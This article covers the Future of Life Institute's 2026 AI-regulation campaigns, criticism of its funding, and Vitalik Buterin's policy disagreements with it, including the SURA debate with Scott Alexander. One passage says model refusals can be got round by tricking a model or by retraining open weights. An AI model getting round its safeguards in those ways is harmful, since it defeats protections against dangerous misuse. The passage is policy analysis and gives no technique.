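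Hardin (2026) reported in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI's 2026 advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, would cost up to $8 million and start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is more than FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025. Cardinal & Pine reported in *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements. Hardin did not mention Buterin or the endowment, and FLI has not yet published accounts for 2026.

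The advertisements are mostly about jobs, children and the dignity of work, with little about extinction. There was a practical reason to choose those themes, since research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. FLI has changed how it describes itself in the same way. In 2021 it introduced Buterin to readers as a supporter of effective altruism and wrote mainly about existential risk. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it now denies any affiliation with effective altruism and stresses that AI is "destroying lives today".

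FLI followed the advertisements with the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 and a one-day assembly of more than 650 people in Washington. It also announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm caused by AI companions. After the November midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement*, on FLI's behalf, that "the pro-human movement is winning".

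### Independence and outside criticism

FLI argues that Buterin's unconditional gift protects its independence. It says donors have no say in its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, a past donor who votes as one of five directors under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and AI companies, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those it would turn down. Musk paid for FLI's first grants programme, soon after its founding.

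These rules cover who may give money, but a director may still have a financial interest in an AI company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. FLI is hostile to companies like Anthropic, so it is hard to argue that the investment has softened FLI's positions.

A harder problem is that no outside funder can withhold money if FLI makes a bad decision. Most charities have to persuade donors every year, but FLI can rely on funding from Lightcone, whose board is nearly identical to its own. This arrangement also frees FLI from pressure by AI companies.

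In March 2024, Politico drew attention to the presence of such a large fund in AI policy with an article headlined "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". That figure was the tokens' recorded value rather than the cash they raised, and FLI had already passed on most of the money.

Political opponents have made broader accusations. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counts more than $1 billion from a few donors, including Buterin and Tallinn, for work on existential risk from AI. If her total includes all of Buterin's gift, it includes a lot of money that had not reached any campaign. FLI spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, too little to easily explain why polls show wide support for regulation.

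A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, placed FLI in a network centred on Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of that report deceptive. FLI's financial accounts make the claim about FLI unlikely, since all donors other than Lightcone gave it less than $750,000 in total from 2023 to 2025.

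Some people who share FLI's worries think it already has enough money. The post *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, on a forum for effective altruists, classed FLI as "good but not funding-constrained" and recommended smaller groups instead.

FLI is also no longer the only rich organisation in the field. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). Both can spend on elections through their political committees, but US law forbids FLI to do so because it is a charity.

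## Buterin's disagreement with the institute over AI policy, 2026

On 13 March 2026, Buterin published a long post on X about his relationship with FLI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening, where he wrote that people often brought up his donation and connected him to FLI's policy work. He wanted to clarify that connection and where his views differed from FLI's.

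By Buterin's account, FLI won him over in 2021 with a "comprehensive roadmap" for all the major existential risks, including biological, nuclear and AI. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes the passage. The roadmap also covered work for peace and what he called "pro-epistemics", meaning helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. He wrote that FLI had since gone through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method.

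FLI's record mostly supports Buterin's account. In 2021 FLI launched a grants programme as broad as the roadmap he describes, and by 2025 FLI was spending far more on reaching the public. But the change was more gradual than "pivot" suggests, because FLI was already lobbying the European Commission in August 2021, about three months after the gift.

Buterin also said FLI's reasons, as it explained them to him, were that AGI is approaching quickly and that somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Malwa (2026) reports in CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* that Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about those concerns.

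### Whether big political campaigns backfire

Buterin's broadest objection is to "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes him as writing that it can easily provoke a backlash, or solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. A solution can be both if everyone's safety depends on a few people enforcing a rule, because those people gain a lot of power and everyone is exposed once somebody gets around the rule.

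Buterin's own gift has contributed to some backlash. When David Sacks argued in 2025 that distrust of AI is manufactured, he relied on a count of donations that included Buterin's.

FLI's reply about lobbying budgets is good, though. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, started with at least twelve times the maximum cost of FLI's 2026 advertising campaign. If FLI stopped campaigning, its opponents would carry on, and legislators would hear less from FLI's side.

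That justifies FLI's taking part in politics, but it isn't evidence that the laws it wins will be good. Buterin's objection is also incomplete, because almost any large campaign could have unintended results, including campaigns he might support. He needs to show that FLI's in particular is likely to go wrong. He used FLI's work on biosafety as his example.

### Refusals, open models and a single dominant company

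Buterin wrote that FLI's main approach to biosafety had been to put safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. He called this "very fragile". People can sometimes trick a model into answering, and someone with a copy can retrain it not to refuse.

Imperfect safeguards can still help, because they stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them and slow down some of the others. Buterin's warning against "putting all your eggs" into the strategy is consistent with this. He disagrees with FLI over how much it relies on refusals.

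FLI does not seem to rely much on the safeguards companies build into their models. Its two best-known proposals, the 2023 pause and the 2025 ban on superintelligence, would stop companies from building certain systems. FLI has also funded research into the weaknesses of current safeguards, including work by its fellows on the flaws of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main ways companies train models to refuse requests.

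Buterin's larger fear is about where a reliance on refusals leads, and his argument has several steps:

1. Anyone can download an open model (one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves) and remove its refusals.
2. A government that depends on refusals for safety will therefore want to ban open models.
3. Once only closed models are left, it will be tempted to help "one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance" and keep everyone else behind.
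4. The rest of the world will then see that company, and the country behind it, as an enemy.

The step from refusals to a ban on open models is hard to fault, at least for models capable enough to be very dangerous. The next step is much weaker, because a country could ban open models and still have several closed companies competing under the same rules, and could break up or restrain any company that got too far ahead.

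FLI rejects the outcome in step 3. It discourages its fellows from working for Anthropic, OpenAI and their main rivals, and it refuses money from those companies. Its proposed ban on superintelligence would apply to every company. Although Tallinn invested in Anthropic, FLI has never campaigned for Anthropic to win.

Buterin has more reason to worry about how FLI's policies would affect open models. The ban in FLI's 2025 statement doesn't distinguish between open and closed systems, so it would also cover an openly published superintelligence. FLI also campaigned for SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which opponents said would discourage companies from releasing large open models. Neither position is a call to ban open-source AI in general, and most open models are far from superintelligent. But a government enforcing FLI's ban would have to stop developers from publishing a model that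 others could easily build up into a superintelligence, and it might block less capable models as a precaution.

Buterin was probably also thinking of companies that do want to stay ahead. According to MEXC's *Can ‘AI safety’ be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026), he criticised Anthropic in the same period and warned that AI safety might become indistinguishable from the attitude that "our company/our country deserves to run the world". If that happened, people in other countries would have good reason to distrust anyone who talked about safety. This criticism applies more strongly to a company racing to build advanced AI than to a charity trying to stop the race.

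### Exemptions for national security

Buterin's last objection applies to regulation more widely. He argued that governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their own national security organisations, which are often a source of the danger. His example was leaks from government laboratories. In one well-documented case, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

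The AI Act, which FLI counts among its successes, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries insist on controlling their own security, so FLI could hardly have removed the exemption by lobbying harder.

A law with this gap can still do some good. Private companies build the most capable AI models, and governments buy from them, so rules for the companies also affect what armies and intelligence agencies can get. The exemption matters more for a ban on superintelligence. If a government forbade companies to build it and then built it in secret, the ban would have moved the danger out of public view. A ban would have to bind governments too, and they would need some way to check on each other.

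### Buterin's alternative: defensive acceleration

Buterin would rather build things that protect people whether or not anyone obeys a rule. He calls this d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though he has said the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism*, an essay from late 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted faster progress in technology generally. Buterin wanted to give priority to technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack.

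Buterin used geography to explain his reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He said people on the open Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered, while islands and mountains were easier to defend and so tended to produce freer societies. Better defensive technology, he said, could make the whole world more like the mountains.

The idea has attracted some investors. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, set up a d/acc programme inspired by the essay. According to 80,000 Hours, it gave participants a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in what they built.

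In his March post Buterin said he had recently allocated about $40 million to work of this kind. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) reported that a large part was for secure hardware. His priorities were:

- **Secure hardware:** computer chips that are hard to tamper with or to use for spying on their owners.
- **Cybersecurity:** software that people can check for flaws, so that attackers using AI cannot easily bring down important systems.
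- **Pandemic defence:** better air filters, and equipment that constantly tests for the genetic material of viruses so that health officials notice an outbreak early.

An air filter, for example, has an advantage over refusals because it removes much of a dangerous virus from the air whether the virus came from nature, a terrorist or a government laboratory. Buterin wants developers to publish their designs openly so that every country can use them and no company controls them.

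The sum is small for such a long list. It is about 8% of what FLI raised from his tokens, though five times the maximum budget of FLI's 2026 advertising campaign. It could pay for research and prototypes, but fitting good air filters in schools and offices around the world would cost far more. Governments would probably have to fund or mandate much of that, which would take political campaigning.

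FLI's best argument against d/acc is that new chips and filters may arrive too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. They may also be of little use against an AI that can outsmart their designers. Buterin's approach makes more sense if progress is slower, or if the main danger is people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. The two approaches are compatible, since a ban on superintelligence would give people more time to build defences.

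### Where they agree, and whether Buterin regrets the gift

Buterin ended his post more warmly, saying he was "heartened" by some of FLI's recent work, including its research on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. He especially liked the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had announced that month. Bitcoinist describes it as uniting people around "keeping humans in charge" and against the risks of concentrated power. Buterin was pleased that it had support from conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders, and from America, Europe and China.

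The declaration is itself cultural and political action, so Buterin can't object to all such action. He seems to object far more to campaigns that set one group against another, or that would leave a small group in charge, than to ones that bring opponents together.

CoinDesk's report also circulated under the headline *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, followed by the words "and Vitalik regrets it". The text is the same as Malwa's, and Buterin never says in it that he regrets the gift. Malwa comes closest, concluding that FLI is using the money in ways that make Buterin "uncomfortable". The copy with the "regrets" headline links to a CoinDesk address that has "recounts" instead of "regrets".

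Buterin might well have donated differently if he had known how much the tokens would raise and how FLI would use the money. But he wished FLI well and urged it to be careful, which is more like a worried supporter's advice than regret.

### The argument with Scott Alexander

Buterin returned to the idea of a "good-guy" company in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay he published on 28 November 2026. He was answering Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom he had counted among his five greatest heroes since his teens.

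SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters say that people who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their concerns to governments and the media. Alexander opposed this in a post called *Against SURA*. He wanted to keep open another option, "Plan C", which Buterin summarised in four steps:

1. The AI companies that care most about safety race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
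2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe, meaning that its goals match human values.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander wrote that he would prefer a pause that everyone joins, including governments, to Plan C. His second choice would be a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also read him as still supporting a global pause and objecting to campaigners who focus on SURA instead. Mowshowitz disagreed with him, but thought their practical differences were smaller than they looked.

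Buterin based his case on an old essay by Alexander about symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work as well for bad people as for good ones, while asymmetric weapons, such as honest debate, favour whoever is right. Buterin argued that Plan C goes against the ideal of using asymmetric weapons, because a lead in AI gives power to whoever has it, and nearly everyone in a race believes that they are the good side. He thought the plan amounted in practice to the cruder view that America should simply win.

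He also doubted that Plan C would work. It assumes that a superintelligent AI can be made safe and that the leading company can keep control under enormous pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If several companies adopted the plan, each might see the others as the threat. Such distrust has arisen before. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they did not trust Google to develop advanced AI safely, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI.

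Alexander replied that a person who has tried and failed to get a fair agreement should not then press the better side to surrender. He supports Ukraine's right to keep fighting although he thinks war is evil, and he would not want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace answered with a different analogy, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thought the government should arrest both groups.

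The comparisons differ in whether the better side itself creates the danger. Ukraine's army does not risk destroying the world by defending Ukraine, but a careful AI company might destroy the world if it built a superintelligence and made a mistake. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they are dangerous in anyone's hands. But a country can deter its enemies without ever firing them, while Plan C ends with the company releasing its AI. Alexander's case therefore depends on the careful company being much less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster. If it is only slightly safer, joining the race could make things worse by speeding everyone up.

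Buterin said he had only "medium confidence" in his view. He suggested several alternatives to Plan C, including a "transparent sandbox" in which countries would each hold part of an AI model's weights, so that no single organisation had the whole model. This would give each country something close to a veto, but only if nobody kept a complete copy. He also wanted wider access to defensive tools and more cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

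Buterin is now close to FLI on whether a careful company should race ahead, but they are further apart on open models. Buterin sympathises with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, because they keep a few closed companies from controlling the technology. FLI's ban on superintelligence would also have to stop those laboratories if they came close to building it.
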